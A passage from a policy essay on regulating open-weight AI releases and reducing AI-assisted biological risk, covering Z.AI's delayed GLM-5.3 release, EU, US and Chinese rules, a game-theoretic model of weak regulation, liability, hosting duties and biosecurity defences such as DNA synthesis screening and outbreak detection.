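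Even so, Z.AI showed that a developer of open weights can announce a danger, give defenders early access and still publish soon afterwards. Z.AI's further training of its previous release, GLM-5.2, more than tripled the model's ability to exploit flaws on one test. Few people who downloaded GLM-5.2 could match that training, but a worst-case test of the model should have allowed for some of that improvement.

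The precedent is less reassuring for biology. The model card for *GLM-5.3* reports scores for coding, cybersecurity and general work, but no biological or safety tests. Its predecessor had refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. Z.AI delayed the weights because of one dangerous ability, but publishing them also released whatever biological ability the model had. A delay of eleven days may be long enough to repair some software, but it is too short for a laboratory trial like the one with novices, which needed eight weeks for the experiments alone.

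## Setting rules and incentives for developers who release weights

Z.AI alone decided whether to hold back GLM-5.3's weights, how long to wait, and when it had tested enough. Another developer with the same model could have published the weights on the first day. Governments could limit that freedom in many ways, from monitoring what developers publish to forbidding some releases. Four questions help compare these options. Does the policy bind the least careful developer, who does the most damage when misusers can switch models? Does it take effect before publication, while it can still prevent harm? Does it leave harmless models unrestricted? Does it cover releases from other countries?

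| Policy | Binds the least careful? | Acts before publication? | Spares harmless models? | Reaches foreign releases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring without restriction | No | No | Yes | Yes, once they are public |
| Required disclosure and audits | Yes, but only to report | Yes, if due before release | Yes, with a sensible threshold | Only from firms with business in the country |
| Testing triggered by capability | Yes, if failing has consequences | Yes | Mostly | Only from firms with business in the country |
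| Required data filtering | Yes | Yes, before training | Partly, since it costs some useful biology | Only from firms with business in the country |
| Limits on release by size or origin | Yes | Yes | No | Barely, since people can still download the file |
| Liability and insurance | Poorly, if they have little money | Only through fear of a later bill | Yes | Rarely |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Yes, on platforms that comply | At the moment of upload | Yes, if limited to models that fail a test | Yes, on the same platforms |
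| Public funding of safeguards | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if foreign developers adopt them |
| International agreement | Yes, among members | Yes | Depends on the terms | Yes, among members |

### Watching and waiting

The US government tried monitoring first. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, reported on open weights, as President Biden had ordered. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government collect evidence of risk, evaluate it, and prepare to act if the evidence became worrying.

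President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), but part of the programme survived in another form. CAISI tests prominent open models, including DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, and it can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one. But it ran these tests after the models were published, and no federal rule specifies what should happen after an alarming result.

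*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends waiting. It argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first small one, so campaigners should use their influence only on dangers that give no warning. On this view, biological terrorism would give a warning. Most past attacks by non-state groups killed nobody, and AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. The first AI-assisted attack might kill two people, and governments would then panic and ban open weights.

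The main weakness, which the post acknowledges, is that attempts may be too rare to provide a warning in time. If there is one attempt every two years on average, and open models take two years to go from modest to drastic help, the chance of no attempt in between is about 37 per cent. The post predicts that AI will make attacks deadlier but also more frequent, and the higher frequency would make a timely warning more likely. If the number of attempts quadrupled, the chance of no attempt would fall to 2 per cent. But if models also made the same progress in six months, it would return to 37 per cent.

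Investigators would also have to find out that AI had helped, and a private copy of an open-weight model may leave no record of its use. A ban after the first attack would leave all previously published models in circulation. The post predicts that hacking will get the government's attention first. That may well be right, but rules that follow a wave of hacking will probably address hacking rather than biological misuse.

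### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3 turned this into a public fight. The Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), dated 24 July. The first version, posted by Nvidia, had 25 signatories. By 2 August there were 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

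The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers cannot control modified copies. It argues against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because outside researchers can find flaws in open models and develop safeguards for them. It adds that closed models can also be breached or misused, so relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

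Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed instead that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risks are those of a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.)

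Both sides have money at stake, since open models widen the market for Nvidia's chips and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their positions are closer than the publicity suggested, because neither wants to ban open-weight models and both would tie restrictions to evidence. They disagree about two factual claims, that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case.

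For biology, Amodei's argument is stronger on the second point. The letter never mentions biology, and its examples come from software, where a defender can use a model to repair a flaw in days. The arguments on the first point are more evenly matched. Open weights made the studies of filtering and tamper resistance possible, so openness does help researchers develop safeguards, but they can do that work on weak models and harmless stand-in subjects without the most capable model being published.

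"Demonstrated harms" could mean an attack that has happened or a test showing that a model would make one easier. If the signatories accept the second meaning, their position is close to Amodei's. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails the test. Astral Codex Ten noticed this omission and observed that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If open-weight developers have no way to pass the test, it effectively bans them from releasing weights.

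### What European law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on releases. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model, open or closed, must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

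The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code describes open weights as hard to monitor after release, and so emphasises safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model. The French developer Mistral, known for its open weights, reportedly committed to the Code, while Meta declined to sign.

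The Code allows two kinds of comparison with other models. Under one, a developer may do a lighter assessment if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. The developer must know enough about the reference model and know of no difference that would increase the risk. A developer of open weights could hardly use a hosted model as the reference, since publishing the weights is a difference that increases the risk. This test is stricter than most of the company clauses about competitors.

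Under the second comparison, a developer need not apply the Code's security measures against theft to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. That is sensible for a single model, because a thief would gain little. But each advance in open weights lowers the security the Code requires for every weaker closed model, including one that is better at biology than its overall capability suggests.

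On the four tests, the Act does well on timing and fairly well on binding careless developers, since its duties apply to foreign firms that put models on the European market, though developers with no European business have less to fear. Its main weakness is that specialised biological models, and many smaller models that people can run at home, fall well below its threshold. Gomes points out that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only after a significant change, which leaves a gap because removing refusals takes almost no computing. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but such an order comes too late once the weights are public.

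### American and Chinese rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and puts its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law forbids publishing weights or requires developers to get approval first. A developer with weak safeguards can comply by describing them accurately, although publicity may pressure it to improve them.

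Federal policy is mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks some developers to give the government 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that President Trump had put off signing a broader version and that the final order creates no licence or permit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order focuses on advanced cyber capabilities.

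In August the White House showed companies the testing framework that followed from the order. The framework exempted American open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that the framework covers only closed American models with leading cyber abilities, though open models might come under review later if their abilities jump.

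The framework examines models that a company can still withdraw and leaves out those that nobody can. For biological misuse, the irreversibility of releasing weights would suggest nearly the opposite priority. Skill at virology doesn't bring a model under the framework. CAISI's separate agreements with major developers do cover biosecurity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), but these are voluntary too. Thirty days is also too short for a laboratory trial with novices.

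Congress is considering a firmer approach in the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call (2026) reported. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Large developers would have to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers catastrophic risks and deployment decisions. Licensed independent organisations would verify their work, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Regulators would also have 180 days to define which modifications to a model are substantial. This could close part of the gap that Gomes found in Europe.

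The bill may look quite different next year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan was reworking it to override only weaker state laws. States could then keep or pass stricter rules on releasing weights. The June draft would have overridden stricter state laws too.

China's main rules are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services. They apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights more than on the particular dangers of advanced models. They regulate services offered to the public in China, so they fit a chatbot better than a file that people download abroad. A national AI safety framework revised in September 2025 includes biological weapons knowledge and open-source models among its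 concerns, but it is only guidance.

Chinese policy otherwise encourages openness. In July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI's advance. The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary.

### Testing, filtering and tiered release

Rules that treat all open-weight models alike are too blunt. According to Özcan and colleagues, some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others. They propose tiered release, in which developers open a model further only as they produce credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Tse and colleagues gave developers a similar scheme of green, yellow and red zones, but Özcan and colleagues also address governments, standard-setters and outside evaluators. They note that one company can now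 freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

A binding version would need a cheap first test, because a full one is expensive. If there were 1,000 open releases a year, 5 of them dangerous, and a full worst-case test cost $1 million, testing every model would cost $1 billion. A quick screen that picked out 50 models, including all 5 dangerous ones, would cut the cost of full testing to $50 million and let developers publish the other 950 without delay. The screen should measure biological ability directly, because one based on training compute would miss the small specialised models.

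The full test should then cover the modified model, for the reasons shown by OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. The rule must also set the criteria for passing. It could require that a model give no more help than unguarded models the same people can already run, and that total risk stay under a cap. Without the cap, a series of small increases in risk would pass. A developer whose model failed could still host it, publish a version without the dangerous knowledge, or return with new evidence, so failing would not be a permanent ban on publishing.

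Governments could instead require developers to filter hazardous biology out of the training data. This measure acts earliest, and it reduces the temptation to publish a finished model whose test results arrive too late. But if the rule only prescribes a method, a developer might comply by running a poor filter, then publish a model whose missing knowledge can be restored for less than $100, as happened with filtered protein models. A better rule would require a result, such as that the model still fails biological tests after a stated amount of further training. Such a rule would also allow for modular training, which Amodei mentions as a possible way to make open models safer.

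Licence terms are a weaker limit than any of these, because someone willing to commit mass murder will not be deterred by breaching a contract. Özcan and colleagues cite the case of Chinese researchers who allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes, even though Meta's licence prohibited military use.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A rule can also make matters worse if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies, a creator that builds a general-purpose model and an adapter that turns it into a product for a particular use. Before either starts work, a regulator announces minimum safety levels and the two companies agree how to divide the revenue. The creator then brings the model to safety level β₀, and the adapter raises it to β₁.

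In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the creator's share of revenue is δ, the two companies gain:

- Creator: δβ₁ − β₀²
- Adapter: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

With revenue split equally and no regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If the regulator requires only the adapter to bring the product to 0.40, the adapter will do so even if the creator does nothing, since it would earn 0.20 and spend 0.16. The creator would then gain 0.20 without investing, compared with 0.19 before. It therefore stops investing, and the rule reduces safety by a fifth, from 0.50 to 0.40.

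The table works through other rules with the same formulas:

| Minimum levels | Creator's safety | Final safety | Creator's gain | Adapter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adapter 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Creator 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Creator 0.50, adapter 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.30 for the adapter would change nothing, because the creator would gain only 0.15 by leaving the work to the adapter. A minimum of 0.50 or more could not lower safety either. The minimums that do lower safety are just below the level the companies would have reached anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a harmful range exists for any division of revenue in which both companies get something, at least with costs of this form.

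In the last row, safety doubles and both companies are better off than with no rule. They could not have reached this result by agreement, because the adapter moves last and would save money by doing less than it promised. The rule holds each company to its promise, which may be one reason some developers ask for regulation.

Several of the model's assumptions fit open weights badly: customers pay for safety, everyone obeys the regulator, and an adapter can add safety but never remove it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The creator in the model also reduces its effort because it shares the adapter's revenue. A developer that gives weights away and earns nothing from adapters has δ = 0, so under the formula it has no reason to invest in safety, with or without a rule. Its safeguards come from motives outside the model, such as reputation or conscience.

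The model is still a useful warning against putting every legal duty on the companies that host or adapt open models. Such a law gives the original developer a reason to leave safety to those companies, and someone misusing a private copy never goes through them. To prevent biological misuse, the duty has to start with whoever publishes the weights. However, the model only covers players working on the same product, so it doesn't describe what happens when a rule binds one developer but not its rival.

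### A common minimum, and who is outside it

In the earlier example of OrionAI and NovaMind, when nobody switched provider, each company gained 15 points by loosening its safeguards, whatever its rival did. Both therefore loosened them and ended up worse off than if both had stayed strict.

A penalty of more than 15 points for loosening removes the temptation. If it applies to both companies, both stay strict and finish at −10 instead of −40, and neither incurs the penalty. A strict company also no longer has to fear that its rival will free ride on its restraint. When the companies bear only a tenth of the harm, the penalty has to exceed about 56 points to have the same effect, so a fine that matches a company's own losses from an attack would be far too small.

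If the rule binds only OrionAI, perhaps because NovaMind is in another country, the result depends on whether misusers can switch:

| Who must be strict | People helped if nobody switches | People helped if everybody can switch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, and both loosen | 100 | 100 |
| OrionAI only | 55 | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In the right-hand column, OrionAI gives up the 60 points it would gain by loosening and protects nobody. It would have good reason to lobby for repeal, move abroad, or ask the government to bring NovaMind under the same rule. Its honest customers may also leave for NovaMind, which could then afford better models.

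Anyone able to run open weights can get them from almost anywhere, because a download crosses borders easily. The strongest open models are Chinese, and the best American one is well behind. For now, an American law that stopped domestic releases above a danger threshold would leave the most capable open model available. Such a law would matter more if American developers caught up, or if Chinese developers depended on American releases to build their own models.

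### Liability, insurance and hosting platforms

Liability deters the least careful developers only if they can pay for the damage they cause. If a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of leading to $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year. But a company with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $5,000 a year. Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay some of the cost before any damage occurred. At the same odds, $1 billion of cover would cost at least $100,000 a year, and an insurer might refuse to cover a model that nobody had tested. However, this would cover only a thousandth of the damage, and somebody would have to keep paying premiums for as long as copies of the model existed.

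Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can hold companies responsible for modified models they deploy. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it does little against private individuals who misuse a model. Liability is better suited to identifiable businesses than to rare catastrophes.

Regulating hosting platforms is a more promising way to address foreign releases. A Chinese developer may ignore an American law, but if it wants American users, it will probably post its weights on Hugging Face. According to Gomes, the platform held more than two million public models in 2025, too many to inspect by hand. A law could instead require it to hold back any model that screening flags as highly capable in biology until someone has tested it, and to remove copies of models known to be dangerous if their safeguards have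 been stripped. People intent on misuse could still find the files elsewhere, but fewer opportunists would come across them.

Regulators could also act through companies that run open models for customers or rent out chips. Most individuals can't run a model that needs 64 chips themselves, so they would have to go through such a company. The law could require these companies to check large customers and install biological filters. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Rules for these companies will become less effective as smaller models improve.

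Gomes would go further and build the checks into the chips, so that hardware could prove what kind of job it was running and limit large jobs that lacked such proof. Unlike platform rules, this could reach private copies. Gomes acknowledges that replacing existing chips would take years and that the approach raises questions about surveillance. It also works less well for biology than for general AI, because undoing a filter can take less than a day on one chip and would look like any other small job.

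### Does restriction concentrate access?

Gomes mainly argues that restricting open weights moves risk instead of reducing it. Most countries cannot train a leading model. One study cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer AI chips. If countries that cannot train a leading model lose access to open weights, they must depend on a few foreign companies or find unofficial routes. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff used forbidden AI tools.

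This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's subtitle, which says that restricting access may undermine safety. Smuggling and office workers' use of banned chatbots show that people evade broad restrictions on useful things. Few people need advanced virology, so this evidence doesn't show that many would evade a restriction on it. A government can restrict the few models that fail a biological test and leave a hospital in Brazil free to run all the others. The concern about dependence is a good reason to leave harmless models unrestricted and to give foreign scientists fair access to the restricted ones.

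The letter's point about single points of failure is also partly right. If three companies hold the only models that can do advanced virology, a theft from one of them could undo the restriction, and a scientist whom all three turn away has no alternative. Stronger security would help prevent theft, and an independent appeals process would help scientists who are refused access. Publishing the weights would remove the risk of theft, but only because anyone could then download them.

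Public funding can make a rule easier to accept. The letter asks governments for more computing for researchers, and for shared datasets, evaluation tools and other training resources. In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. It recommended a national initiative with public computing, shared evaluation and lawful access to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

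A government could subsidise developers on condition that they filter their training data, pass a worst-case test and share their methods. Small developers would then meet the standard at lower cost, which addresses the worry that safety rules favour large companies. However, the conditions wouldn't bind developers who turn down the funding, and a subsidy without conditions could produce another capable model whose refusals anyone can remove.

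### Foreign releases and agreement between governments

American policy on Chinese models mostly concerns dependence and espionage. The two committees urged the government to ban these models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open weights, in HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings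 Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*.

These measures may be justified for other reasons, but they do almost nothing to prevent biological misuse. If DoorDash stops using a Chinese model, someone who wants to misuse it can still download it. An American model with the same abilities and no lasting safeguards would be just as dangerous.

Amodei would slow foreign developers by denying China advanced chips and cracking down on large-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers). These measures could give defenders more time before a foreign open model matches a dangerous closed one, but they wouldn't make foreign developers more careful. Gomes takes the success of DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese company built under export restrictions, as proof that such controls cannot prevent capable models from emerging. That is a fair objection to relying on controls alone, but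 they may still delay those models.

Only an agreement would hold both sides to the same minimum standard. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. Little has been agreed so far. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public good without addressing the particular risks of advanced models, and the United States and Britain did not sign. Gomes suggests creating a body for AI with roughly the role that the International Atomic Energy Agency has for nuclear technology, but building it would take many years.

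A narrower agreement might be possible sooner, because few countries can train the most capable models. The United States, China and the EU could agree on one set of biological tests, advance notice of any open release that crosses a threshold, and a waiting period for models that fail the tests. Each government could test its own developers' models and share the results, so they would not have to exchange weights or hazardous data.

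Cheating would be easier to detect than in most arms agreements, since every government could download a published model and repeat the tests. Detection would come too late to stop that model from spreading, but the developer could still lose its next release and its access to foreign customers and platforms. The hardest part may be asking China to accept common limits on open models while the United States denies it the chips to compete with closed ones. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the limits served the same purpose as the chip controls. The most convincing answer would be to apply the same test to American releases, which the White House currently exempts.

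## Protecting against attacks whichever model is used

Governments might take years to agree on a common test for open-weight models, and until then anyone can download whatever the least careful developer publishes. Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses, because they act on the materials needed for an attack or on the outbreak it would cause. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) includes several of these among nine measures. Defence in depth means putting barriers all along the route to an attack, so that someone who gets past one still meets others.

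The report plans for pandemics at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Steph Guerra, its lead author, said on RAND's podcast that COVID-19 caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, while the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, so a natural pandemic has already reached this scale. (Greenblatt's figure of 30 million for COVID-19 presumably includes unconfirmed deaths.)

The first three columns of this table follow RAND's account of the measures. The last two are inferences from how each measure works.

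| Measures | What they involve | Whom they mainly affect | After a release of unguarded weights | If only the United States acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three on information and AI tools | Safeguards for open models, managed access to sensitive AI systems | People with few resources or little expertise | Much weaker | Much weaker, since foreign models remain available |
| One on materials | Wider screening of biological products and the people who buy them | People with few resources or little expertise | Still works | Weaker, since buyers can order abroad |
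| Two on detecting misuse | Monitoring how people use AI models, sharing warning signs | Anyone who leaves traces, including some who can get round restrictions | Monitoring misses private copies, but other traces remain | Weaker, since foreign companies' warnings are missing |
| Three on outbreaks | Early warning, attribution, rapid response | States and well-funded groups, by making an attack less worthwhile | Still work | Partly weaker, since an outbreak may start abroad |

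RAND finds that several of the nine measures lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Medical response probably loses the least, because a country can vaccinate its own people whatever its neighbours do.

### Checking orders for DNA

A model can describe a virus's genetic sequence, but someone still has to make the physical DNA or RNA. Many laboratories order it from specialist companies. In DNA synthesis screening, the company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decides whether to fill the order.

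For years the US government only recommended these checks. Health department guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, asks suppliers to verify the recipient of any worrying sequence and to keep records of the transfer. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that carries penalties and takes full effect in October 2027. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative explains the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

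Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen all but the shortest orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The same researchers must also buy benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, only from certified suppliers. These machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who violates these rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

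The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, describes other limits. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy as likely to make misuse harder, but found some of its key wording vague and thought a determined buyer could still evade the checks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it does not cover machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the screeners, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that it would get enough money.

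Congress could close the largest gap by covering every supplier. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants the next Congress to combine the Senate bill with a House bill.

Other countries are moving in the same direction. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding checks in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) points out that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that China alone has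 about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, and recommends putting screening on the agenda of the two countries' AI talks.

Trade may spread screening rules faster than diplomacy. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that many foreign suppliers will adopt screening for commercial reasons if they must screen to sell in the American market. Such a requirement would have little effect on suppliers with no American customers.

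### Performance, and the temptation to skip checks

Screening software seems fairly good at recognising dangers experts have already listed. EBRC (2025), a research consortium for engineering biology, reported that NIST's test data had proved effective and that industry generally supported the pass marks. New designs are harder to catch. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a team at Microsoft used AI protein design tools to get past screening and then fixed the weakness, though Endy doubted the fix would be enough. EBRC wants the definition of a worrying sequence to go beyond lists of organisms and reflect the sequence's own hazard. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that efforts to expand the lists are at an early stage and could quickly fall behind.

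Public figures on compliance are scarce, but campaigners' targets give some idea of how much remains to be done. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) sets out a strategy for the whole field, and *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restates its goals for 2030. These are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. The goals also include keeping screening cheap and easy for honest customers, and preventing misusers from working out which suppliers are lax.

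Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and 90 per cent of those would catch a particular dangerous order. A buyer who chooses a supplier at random then has a 28 per cent chance of getting the material. If a refusal has no consequences, the buyer can try elsewhere and has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts. If the first refusal instead leads to a report that the authorities act on in time, the chance stays at 28 per cent. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen succeeds every time, so it is important to keep that information from spreading.

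Gammack, who heads a company that makes synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier may win business by skipping screening, which costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. Many responsible companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system and asks Congress for enforceable rules.

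This resembles the weakest-link problem with AI safeguards, but it is easier to fix. Officials can inspect a lax supplier's premises, and because the supplier must make and ship something for every order, it can refuse dangerous orders as soon as it starts screening. A developer that has published unguarded weights can't block later misuse of copies people have already downloaded.

### Pooling warning signs

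One company often sees too little to tell a dangerous customer from an ordinary scientist. Someone might try several AI models, ask several DNA suppliers for quotes and buy equipment elsewhere. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reproduces RAND's summary, explains that such signs can look ambiguous separately but form a recognisable pattern together. RAND concludes that recognising the pattern requires a central system for sharing information, which no single company or agency can provide.

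Suppose a million people use AI for biology, order DNA and buy laboratory equipment, and 8 of them are dangerous. An AI company, a DNA supplier and an equipment supplier each flag half of the dangerous people and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who must have flagged the person | Dangerous people identified | Harmless people identified |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA supplier | 4 | About 10,000 |
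| The DNA and equipment suppliers | 2 | About 100 |
| Both suppliers and the AI company | 1 | About 1 |

Police could not usefully investigate 10,000 people for each company, but they could investigate two. However, the strictest test misses seven of the eight dangerous people, so investigators would also want to look at some people with only two flags.

In practice, false alarms would overlap more than these do. A legitimate virologist may ask an AI model about a virus, order part of its genome and buy the equipment to study it, all for the same project. If each step raises an alarm, the three together are little more informative than one. A warning system therefore needs to count alarms and also check whether an institution can vouch for the work.

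The system is less useful when weights are published, but it still helps. If the dangerous people use private copies, the AI company has nothing to report, and investigators are left with the second row of the table, which has about 100 harmless people and 2 dangerous ones. But the DNA supplier still sees the order, so someone who downloads a model to avoid being watched may be noticed for the first time when they buy materials.

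Companies will understandably hesitate to share customers' names with competitors or the police, because scientists' requests reveal unpublished research and a mistaken warning could damage a career. RAND lists legal clarification among the investments its strategy needs. A workable system could share limited details once a case reaches an agreed level of concern, delete unfounded warnings and let people challenge a refusal. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the ways AI developers can help with protections outside their own products include information sharing, reporting and support for defensive research.

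### Catching and containing an outbreak

If an attack succeeds, the number of deaths depends heavily on how soon somebody notices. Laboratories can test sewage for viral genetic material, which may reveal an infection before many patients reach hospital. They can also sequence samples to see whether a virus is new. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends both, along with a network of laboratories and steady funding to keep them ready between emergencies.

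Early warning is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, a warning 20 days earlier lets the response begin with one-sixteenth as many people infected. That may be few enough for health workers to trace contacts and isolate the sick. The warning saves fewer lives if officials wait for certainty, or if hospitals lack the staff and supplies to act on it.

Attribution means working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. Investigators can look for signs of engineering in the genome and combine what they find with intelligence and police work. Guerra argued in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that early detection and attribution might deter a state with a weapons programme. A government that expects other countries to contain the outbreak and identify the culprit has less to gain from an attack and more to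 fear. This is why RAND counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. Such deterrence would do much less to discourage someone who wants to kill at random and doesn't expect to survive.

A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) describes the tools for a robust biological defence as largely available but not yet joined into one system. It adds that AI can help with detection, attribution and the rapid development of treatments. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI its sixteenth technology priority after a meeting in June 2026 and called for investment in all three areas.

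How well these defences work depends partly on what AI can design. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher argues that AI can help people change existing viruses but can't invent a novel one from nothing, so the most important defence is being able to stop pandemics of known viruses. Guerra is more worried about novel viruses, and the podcast's host cited an experiment in which AI models designed new viruses that infect bacteria. If Guerra is right to worry, stockpiles for known diseases will help less, and laboratories will have to develop tests and vaccines from scratch more quickly. Sewage testing and spare hospital capacity are worth having in either case, and they also help against natural pandemics.

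### Why layers add less than they seem to

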